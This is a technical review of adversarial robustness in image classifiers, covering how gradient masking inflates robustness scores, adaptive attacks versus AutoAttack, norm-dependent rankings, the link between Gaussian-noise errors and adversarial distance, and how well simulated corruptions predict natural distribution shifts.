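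Athalye and colleagues got past such steps using backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real rounding to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding left every value unchanged. The resulting direction is approximate but often good enough. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that engineers already used essentially the same trick to train networks with low-precision numbers. Against a random defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Adversarial training in the style of Madry and colleagues withstood these attacks, and it is still the basis of the leading models.

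The problem persisted even after researchers knew about it. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined newer defences whose developers had tried to adapt their attacks to the defence, and found that better-adapted attacks still broke many of them. RobustBench lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Two were published at major conferences and two as preprints.

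AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, because it is a fixed set of four attacks and a new defence may happen to resist all of them. For one defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of PGD lowered it to 7.40%. Another model's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers tried images made by attacking a different model. Such transferred attacks are useful against gradient masking because they don't need the defended model's gradient.

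RobustBench therefore publishes the best known figure beside the AutoAttack one. The difference between them can reverse a conclusion, as it did for MeanSparse. Developers add this operator to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The adapted attacks used PGD with an approximate gradient for the operator. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench's separate list for that 100-category dataset.

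| Dataset and original network | Original (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

When tested with AutoAttack, each of the three networks scored between one and two points higher with the operator. Under the adapted attack, all three did slightly worse with the operator than without it.

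To design an adaptive attack, a tester asks why the defence might stop existing methods and then changes the method to suit. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without this step of very limited use. They also list checks for a faulty search. Many small steps should beat one large step. A method with access to gradients should beat one without, and both should do more damage than random noise. Raising the limit on the size of the perturbation should raise the attacker's success, and at a large enough limit accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. With a limit of 128 on the scale from 0 to 255, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so if a model still appears to score 40%, the attack is faulty.

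These checks can reveal a flawed test, but passing them doesn't prove that a test is sound. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass their whole checklist.

### Changes outside the set

Even a perfect search covers only the changes it allows. A person would hardly notice if a photograph moved one pixel to the side, but where a black area meets a white one, some colour values change by 255, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ limit. Robust accuracy for the norm ball therefore does not directly measure robustness to shifts or rotations. Carlini and colleagues, following work by Engstrom and colleagues (2017), recommend testing both whenever a developer presents a defence as general. These tests can be more conclusive than PGD because the set is small enough for a tester to try every version of an image. Seven horizontal positions, seven vertical ones and 31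 angles make 1,519 versions. The result is exact for that grid, but not for the positions and angles in between.

Changing the norm is enough to undo much of a model's robustness. Scionis and colleagues attacked models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under several norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, their ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker switch 12 values from one extreme to the other, or spread the same total over more values. The usual ℓ∞ limit allows a total of about 96, but only a small change to each value. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, using the lower of the figures from AutoAttack and the researchers' own attacks.

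| Norm used in training | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, top-ranked model | 66.5 | 62.7 | 7.8 |
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 4.4 |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 | 44.0 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| ℓ1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 51.7 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 35.5 | 58.9 | 40.3 |
| ℓ0 (number of changed pixels) | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

Each column uses a different limit, so scores are only fairly compared within a column. The two ResNet-18 models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and come from the same research team. The one trained against ℓ2 scored 13 points lower under the ℓ∞ attack than the one trained against ℓ∞, but 39 points higher under the ℓ1 attack. The model trained on three norms at once has no score as low as the 7.8% in the first row, but in each column, some model trained on a single norm beats it. Differences in model size and training data may explain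 part of that gap.

Carlini and colleagues would not count the 7.8% as a broken defence, because the developers claimed robustness only under ℓ∞. That is fair to the developers, but a user who can't control which changes an attacker makes still needs to know the figure.

Model rankings also depend on the size of the limit. Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error on each image, rather than for any such change within a fixed limit. Robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of images whose smallest harmful change is larger than ε, so one set of results covers every limit. When they varied the limit under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, the model that ranked first over the whole range had 66.5% robust accuracy at the standard limit of 8/255, behind two others with 67.8%.

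They also combined these attacks into sets with a fixed computing budget and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models not used to choose the sets. At the standard ℓ2 limits, their largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, lowering robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. One ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, so AutoAttack's figure had been at least 4.8 points too high. Under ℓ∞, the focus of most defence research, AutoAttack was still ahead by an average of 0.2 points. The new sets contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets can't properly assess a defence that masks its gradients. A careful tester would run both AutoAttack and one of the new sets and keep the lower result for each image.

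### How robust are the best models?

Models have improved greatly on the standard CIFAR-10 test. On RobustBench, the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% and a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The leading model, published in 2024 and trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. An attacker limited to changes of 8/255 can still overturn at least a fifth of the leading model's correct answers.

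*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best robust accuracy of 62.12% on ImageNet, where the limit is half as large, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. This result is for a model with the MeanSparse operator, tested with AutoAttack alone. Adapted attacks lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse models by two to three percentage points on the smaller datasets, so the ImageNet figure may well be too high.

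Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy models lose when they are hardened. He compared 186 hardened models from RobustBench with ordinary ones in four groups, defined by dataset and norm. The hardened models' clean accuracy was lower than that of the best ordinary model for the same dataset by an average of 7.7 points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 12.0 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 17.9 for ImageNet and 29.5 for CIFAR-100.

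These gaps overstate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures or more training data. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a similar architecture, the average gaps fell to 3.5, 7.6, 8.5 and 17.5 points. This comparison is rough, since about half of the matches rely on a related architecture. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%, but only 1.1 points behind the standard network listed on RobustBench. The gap to the best ordinary model is more relevant to a buyer choosing between finished models, and the architecture-matched gap is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to harden a model.

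A model with high robust accuracy may still sort images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four hardened ImageNet classifiers with images designed to make them disagree. For each pair of classifiers, a search adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier was confident that the image showed, for example, a lion and the other was confident that it showed a race car. The researchers made 1,008 of these images and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories, with ten people judging each image.

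People mostly agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' low scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them matched each person's choice, so the average over all four had to be about 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier consistently matched people's choices more often than the others did, but it didn't.

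The result for 17 other hardened models that were not used to make the images is a better guide. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between participants. The images were still unusually hard because the search had selected them for fooling similar models, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller. But people found the images fairly easy to classify, and testing the models on the changes that adversarial training had prepared them for would not have revealed the gap.

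## Does robustness to noise and weather imply robustness to attack, or the reverse?

Corruption tests are easier to run well than attacks, but a good score in noise and fog is mostly not evidence of safety against an attacker. Image models trained only to resist corruptions tend to have accuracy near zero under attack. Whether training against attacks helps with corruptions depends on the corruption. Such adversarial training usually makes a model better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. Attacks are still mathematically linked to one corruption, Gaussian noise.

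### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues start from the error set, the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A corruption test measures how often random changes to a photograph land in this set. An attack looks for the point in the set closest to the photograph. In general, neither result determines the other, because an error set can be small but close to the photograph, or large but far from it.

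For a linear classifier, however, one does determine the other. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so the boundary between its two answers is flat. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and μ the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier gets wrong. The ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

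d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the same expression as the guaranteed radius in randomized smoothing, with μ in place of 1 − p. With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. Noise changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical noisy copy is much farther away, at σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. If 1% of random changes of that size fool the classifier, an attacker can fool it with a change about 24 times smaller.

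As with PGD's tailored changes, the attack differs from the noise in its direction. The noise moves the image 5.54 in total but typically only about 0.1 straight towards the boundary, while an attacker puts the whole change into that direction. If the image had only three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, and the attacker would have no advantage. The gap grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is wider for larger images.

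The formula also shows why a good score in noise is weak evidence about attacks. These are the distances for a linear classifier with σ = 0.1:

| Noisy copies classified correctly | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.23 |
| 99.9% | 0.31 |
| 99.99% | 0.37 |
| 99.99997% | 0.50 |

To withstand every change within RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the classifier would have to misclassify no more than about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. That error rate is too low to distinguish from zero on any ordinary corruption benchmark. Training on noise doesn't bring the error rate close to that level. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15, it correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

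### What holds for every model

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any model. If a model gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is less than half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). For example, if 1% of copies are errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within about 0.23 of an error.

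The bound comes from thickening the error set, which means adding every point within a distance ε of it. By the theorem, among all sets that contain a given share μ of the Gaussian noise, those with a flat boundary gain the least from thickening. With σ = 1, the thickened set therefore contains at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε) of the noisy copies, which is one half when ε = −Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, since an error set of any other shape lies at least as close to the typical noisy copy. A training method can therefore push errors farther from noisy images than this bound only by reducing the error rate in noise.

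The theorem applies only to noisy copies of an image, so the clean image can be much farther from an error. For example, a model could err only on copies more than 5.71 away from the original. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are that far out, and the typical copy is within 0.2 of an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image would be 5.71 away from any error, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could not make the model err on it. The theorem allows such a model, though nobody has built a network like this.

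The theorem also applies only to Gaussian noise. Fog and blur don't perturb an image evenly in all directions, so the theorem doesn't link the error rate in fog to the distance to the nearest error.

### How real networks compare

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether clean images also have errors close by. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to look for the error nearest to the clean image. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For most images, the distance to the error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

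The formula estimates the scale of the distance better than its exact value. In one example, a network misread 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 from the photograph. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. When any wrong category counted, an attack found an error at only 0.024.

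Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because the errors that attackers find are about as close to the original inputs as one should expect from how often networks fail in noise.

The link also provides an easy check on new defences. A noise test needs no gradient, so gradient masking can't improve the score. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that relied on masking, including JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels per pixel, and random resizing. In Gaussian noise, none of them did better than an undefended network. Poor results in noise are a good reason to distrust a defence, at least one that claims general robustness to small changes. Good results are much less informative, because Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations.

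The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues released for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a clear exception to the link. It resists small ℓ∞ changes but is less accurate than an ordinary network under noise. Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.2% under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which completely corrupts scattered pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

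The digits are nearly pure black and white, and the network appears to have learned to threshold each pixel. Thresholding removes changes too small to cross the threshold, but larger ones flip the pixel. If the threshold is halfway between black and white, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 turns about 1 in 20 black pixels white. The network became robust to the kind of changes it was trained on but more fragile to others.

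### Fog and low contrast

Adversarial training does help with noise on colour photographs. Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks on the corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. The training images for the noise-trained network in this table had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Noise-trained |
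|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, all severities | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur, all severities | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Contrast, mildest | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| Fog, mildest | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

(The fall from 85.7% to 55.3% sometimes appears elsewhere as a result for fog. The paper's detailed results show that it is for contrast, and that the fall for fog was from 76.6% to 44.2%.)

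Part of the gap reflects the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on all images, since it is already 8 points behind at the mildest setting. But going from the mildest to the most severe contrast change lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 9 points and the adversarially trained network's by 31. The noise-trained network did even worse, with an accuracy of 19.4% on images that the ordinary network mostly got right. Someone who looked only at the averages in the last row would choose one of the two hardened networks, even though both would perform worse than the ordinary network in a foggy harbour.

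One possible explanation is that these corruptions fall far outside the norm ball used in training. Halving a picture's contrast around mid-grey takes a white pixel from 255 to about 191, a change eight times the usual ℓ∞ limit. In a related criticism, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that norms describe blur, compression and blocked views poorly because they measure only the size of a change, not its direction or its position in the picture. But size can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training helps with heavy noise, which is also far outside the ball.

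### The frequency account

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked instead at the kind of change. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up its broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up its fine detail. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so compared with a photograph it is mainly a high-frequency change. Many kinds of blur also mostly affect fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mostly affect the broad areas of light and dark.

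On this account, training on noise or on attacks makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern. It then performs well under corruptions that damage the detail but poorly under those that damage the broad pattern.

In one test of this idea, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same ℓ2 size. The ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest. Both hardened networks did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest. In another test, they added random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either hardened network.

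In the most convincing test, the researchers put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies, then trained it on normal images without noise or attacks. It was more accurate than the ordinary network under pixelation (92% against 73%) and glass blur (88% against 57%), but less accurate in fog (82% against 90%) and under contrast changes (69% against 82%). Removing fine detail was enough to produce much the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training.

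The account is less useful for improving robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. The drop may also be partly because the noise doesn't look much like fog.

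Attacks also vary in frequency. The changes PGD made to images to attack the ordinary network had relatively more high-frequency content than photographs do, while those aimed at the adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies. Attacks exploit whatever weakness is left, so compressing or smoothing an image to remove fine detail fails as a defence, although engineers have proposed it several times.

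Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. The pattern in these CIFAR-10 networks is therefore a reason to test a new model in fog, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

More varied training can avoid much of the trade-off between corruptions. AutoAugment trains a network on a learned mixture of image transformations, which its developers tuned only for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from this mixture because the benchmark also contains them. Training on the remaining transformations raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 86% and improved results on 14 of the 15 corruptions.

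Networks can also rely too much on cues other than frequency. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simplified case in which one cue always matches the right answer and another only usually does. A standard example is a photo collection in which most water birds appear in front of water. Training a linear classifier on adversarially altered data could make it rely more on the background, and so do worse on birds in unusual places. But training on ℓ∞ changes reduced this reliance when the background was only moderately informative or the bird was easy to recognise. The experiments used synthetic data, so it is hard to say which case a real photo collection would resemble.

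### Does adversarial training help on average?

Published answers conflict, and much of the conflict comes from how researchers average their results. Yin and colleagues report two averages for the same adversarially trained network. Its average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is 81%, four points higher than the ordinary network's, but its mean corruption error is 108, which is worse than the ordinary network's 100.

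Mean corruption error is measured relative to a baseline, here the ordinary network, so a small loss on an easy corruption can outweigh a large gain on a hard one. A score of 100 matches the baseline, and higher is worse. Under brightness changes, the ordinary network gets 5% of images wrong and the adversarially trained one 13%, for a score of 255. Under impulse noise, adversarial training cuts the error rate from 46% to 31%, for a score of 68. The eight-point loss raises the average about five times as much as the 15-point gain lowers it.

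The choice of corruptions matters just as much. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They chose ten common perturbations, including rotations, colour changes and blocked views, and left out any that largely duplicated another. They scored robustness by dividing a network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

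Training on all ten common perturbations raised a network's average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97, but under white-box PGD attack it scored only 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the standard network. A network trained on PGD attacks scored 0.42 under the same attack, but it averaged 0.85 on the common perturbations, the same as the standard network. Laugros and colleagues concluded that robustness to common perturbations and robustness to attack are independent.

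The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since practice on corruptions clearly gave no protection against attack. The second half is doubtful, because the unchanged average hides large changes that cancelled out:

| Perturbation | Standard network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
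| Sideways shifts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The individual rows differ too much for adversarial training to have no bearing on corruptions. The list contains one noise and one blur. If noise counted three times and blur four times, as in ImageNet-C, the PGD-trained network would score 0.88 and the standard one 0.83, and the same experiment would seem to show that adversarial training helps. A developer should therefore look at the corruptions the system will encounter and ignore the claim about the average.

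### One kind of error or two?

Ford and colleagues make the broader claim that errors under random corruption and under attack are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". An experiment in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) seems at first to contradict this.

The researchers tested whether a model could tell if a curve in a computer-drawn picture crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a list of numbers, so the right answer was always known, and the researchers could estimate how much those numbers must change before the right answer changes. A curve that almost touches itself is close to the true boundary between the two answers, and is hard for people to classify too.

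A network trained on 66 million of these pictures, about 55 times as many as in the ImageNet training set, got 98.75% of new pictures right. Its mistakes were mostly understandable, because about 53% of them were on pictures within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of pictures in general.

Adversarial errors, by contrast, could be found on almost any picture, including many where the crossing was obvious. PGD cut accuracy to 12.86% with pixel changes too small to notice easily. Kindermans and Staats then let the attacker change only the numbers used to draw the curve, so that every result was a picture the program could have drawn. Accuracy under the strongest of these attacks was still 94.8%. Nearly all the damage from the pixel attack came from pictures unlike anything in the training data.

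This shows that adversarial errors differ from ordinary test errors. But Ford and colleagues' argument is about errors on noisy images, and the program would never draw a noisy curve either. A further experiment by Kindermans and Staats supports the link between errors on noisy images and errors under attack. After they trained the network on pictures with Gaussian noise, its accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary. The evidence best fits the view that these two kinds of error are related, and that ordinary errors on clean images are distinct from both.

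Noise training works much less well on real photographs. Ford and colleagues found only a moderate benefit against attacks on ImageNet, which has far fewer images and less reliable labels than the curve dataset. Image size also limits the method. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their pictures, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under an attack with the same change per pixel, and they don't expect the method to scale indefinitely. Even on the smaller pictures, PGD damaged the noise-trained network much more than random noise of the same size did, so a noise test would still have overstated the network's safety.

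### Models that took both tests

Larger comparisons confirm that doing well on corrupted images does not assure robustness to attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models on ordinary images, corrupted images and several differently collected sets of photographs, with and without attacks. Two of the CIFAR-10 models had been trained for corruptions. Their accuracy averaged 83.54% and 80.39% across corrupted images and new photographs, weighted equally, but under attack on the original images it was only 1.00% and 0.16%. The model with the highest accuracy under attack, 70.76%, averaged 76.04% on the corrupted images and new photographs, four to eight points below those two.

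Li and colleagues found that, across their adversarially trained models, robust accuracy on the original images predicted robust accuracy on corrupted images very well. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, a straight line explained 98% of the variation. But on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy showed no clear relationship with plain accuracy on altered data, so a tester who wants both figures has to measure both.

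An attacker can also wait for bad weather. When Li and colleagues attacked images that were already corrupted, robust accuracy averaged 30 points lower in fog and 32 points lower under contrast changes than on clean images. Under Gaussian noise the average drop was only 9 points, but one model lost 46. Standard robust accuracy is measured on clean images, so it would not show these drops.

Modern pretrained models show the same split. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) tested a vision transformer, a network that compares patches from across the whole picture, before and after adversarial training. All the images had the most severe corruption, and the attack was a 20-step PGD search applied on top of it. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

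| Corrupted dataset | Before, no attack | Before, attacked | After, no attack | After, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.01 | 0.00 | 69.58 | 25.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.03 | 0.01 | 43.81 | 11.37 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 35.20 | 0.00 | 19.50 | 2.57 |

On the harder datasets, adversarial training caused a larger drop in accuracy on corrupted images and a smaller gain under attack. For Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by almost 16 points on corrupted images and rose by less than three under attack. A user who expects bad weather but no attackers would be better off with the original model in all three cases.

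Much of that loss comes from lower accuracy overall. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 96.26% to 85.04%. Severe corruption lowered the original model's accuracy by 19 points and the adversarially trained model's by 15, so the adversarially trained model lost slightly less accuracy but started from a lower level.

Architecture can matter as well as training. *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a scene, as a driving system might to separate road from pavement. Each test image had a natural corruption or an attack in only part of the scene. Transformers held up well against the natural corruptions but were highly vulnerable to the attacks, while convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern. Ensembles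 of both types covered a broader range of threats.

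## Do simulated corruptions predict performance on real shifted data?

Scores on simulated corruptions, such as the computer-generated fog in ImageNet-C, only partly predict how well a model will handle real weather or other distribution shifts, which are differences between training data and later data. These scores separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, mostly because strong models do better on everything. They are much less useful for predicting which of two similarly accurate models will hold up better, and they don't give the error rate to expect in use.

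### Drawing fog

Developers simulate weather because they can't control real weather. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) point out in *FogDrive* that lighting and traffic also change in real fog, that nobody can choose the fog's density, and that there is usually no matching clear image of the same scene. ACDC, a widely used dataset of street photographs taken in bad conditions, has only about 1,000 fog images, with no calibrated density.

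The standard physical formula for the colour of a pixel x in fog is

I(x) = J(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β · d(x)).

J is the pixel's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Panwar and colleagues' middle setting for β is 0.03 per metre. At that density, 55% of the light from a car 20 metres away reaches the camera. For a car 100 metres away the figure is 5%, the usual threshold for the limit of visibility.

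ImageNet-C adds fog to ordinary photographs, which lack the per-pixel distances that a driving simulator can supply, so its fog doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does. A person can see that this is wrong, but only tests on real images can show whether it affects a model's performance.

### Test sets of unaltered photographs

The largest comparison comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The simulated conditions included 38 corruptions and several PGD attacks. For the natural conditions they used only unaltered images:

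- ImageNetV2 is a new test set that researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original one.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and shares 113 categories with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames. In one version of the test, the model classifies single frames. In the other, it gets credit only if it is also right on up to 20 similar neighbouring frames.
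- ImageNet-A contains photographs that its makers downloaded from the web and kept because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.

The second version of the video test is a worst-case test on real images, because the model fails if it gets any one of the neighbouring frames wrong.

ImageNet-A also differs from an ordinary sample of photographs, because its makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%). Among stronger models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The images are real, but much of their difficulty is specific to ResNet-50 and weaker models, so a low score is a poor guide to errors in ordinary use.

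Harder images or worse labels can lower accuracy on a new test set, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop on ImageNetV2, because people classify its images about as accurately as the original ImageNet images.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues explain their measures with two hypothetical models. The first classifies 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of shifted ones correctly. The second classifies 90% and 76% correctly. The second is slightly more accurate on shifted images, but they would call the first more robust because its accuracy drops by only 5 points under the shift, compared with 14 for the second.

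To separate robustness from general accuracy, they take the standard models, which developers trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness, and fit a line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. (They first convert each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line.) Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy x. This β has nothing to do with the density of fog. The effective robustness of a model f is

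ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model with a clean accuracy of 80%, and 82% for one with 90%. The first imaginary model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −6.

Relative robustness compares a hardened model f′ with the model f that it came from:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

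If a developer had made the first imaginary model by hardening the second, its relative robustness would be −1 point. The hardening would have lifted the model above the line but caused more errors on shifted images. Like relative corruption error, effective robustness helps researchers judge a method, but a user choosing between these two models should compare their acc₂ and pick the second.

### Little transfer from simulated to natural shifts

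Clean accuracy alone closely predicted shifted accuracy. Across the 78 standard models, the line relating the two explained nearly all of the variation on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on the single frames of YTBB-Robust. Most hardened models lay near the same line, however much they had improved on simulated tests.

In the detailed results, VGG-13 and a ResNet-50 built for randomized smoothing both classify about 70% of clean images correctly. The smoothed network classifies 41% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 29% for VGG-13. Under small PGD attacks, it classifies about 64% correctly, compared with about 19% for VGG-13. Yet their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differs by about half a percentage point.

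The next table gives the correlation between effective robustness on simulated changes and effective robustness on each natural test, for all the models outside the standard group. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

| Natural test | Average of corruptions | Average of PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
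| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to simulated shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural shifts. That is a fair summary of the results for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but it slightly understates the transfer in the video results.

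A correlation also may not mean that robustness to the corruption causes robustness to real shifts. Robustness to brightness changes had one of the highest correlations with robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56 on the released files, but models trained on brightness changes did no better on ImageNetV2 than the line predicted. One network trained on changes in colour saturation lost only 1 point when the testers altered saturation, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but it lost 18 points on the video test, where the ordinary network lost 19.

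Training on much more data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. Among the large-data models that Taori and colleagues single out, the best had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on the four collections of photographs and single frames. One model trained with 300 million extra images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another model trained on the same images was slightly below the line. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures may understate the benefit of today's much larger training sets.

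Whether training on simulated alterations helps seems to depend on the type of real shift. DeepAugment, which trains a network on distorted images, was combined with a second method of altering training images and gave an effective robustness of up to 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The same models showed no gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

### Adversarial training and neighbouring video frames

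The high correlations for attacks in the table come from the test on neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and the test counts the worst of them.

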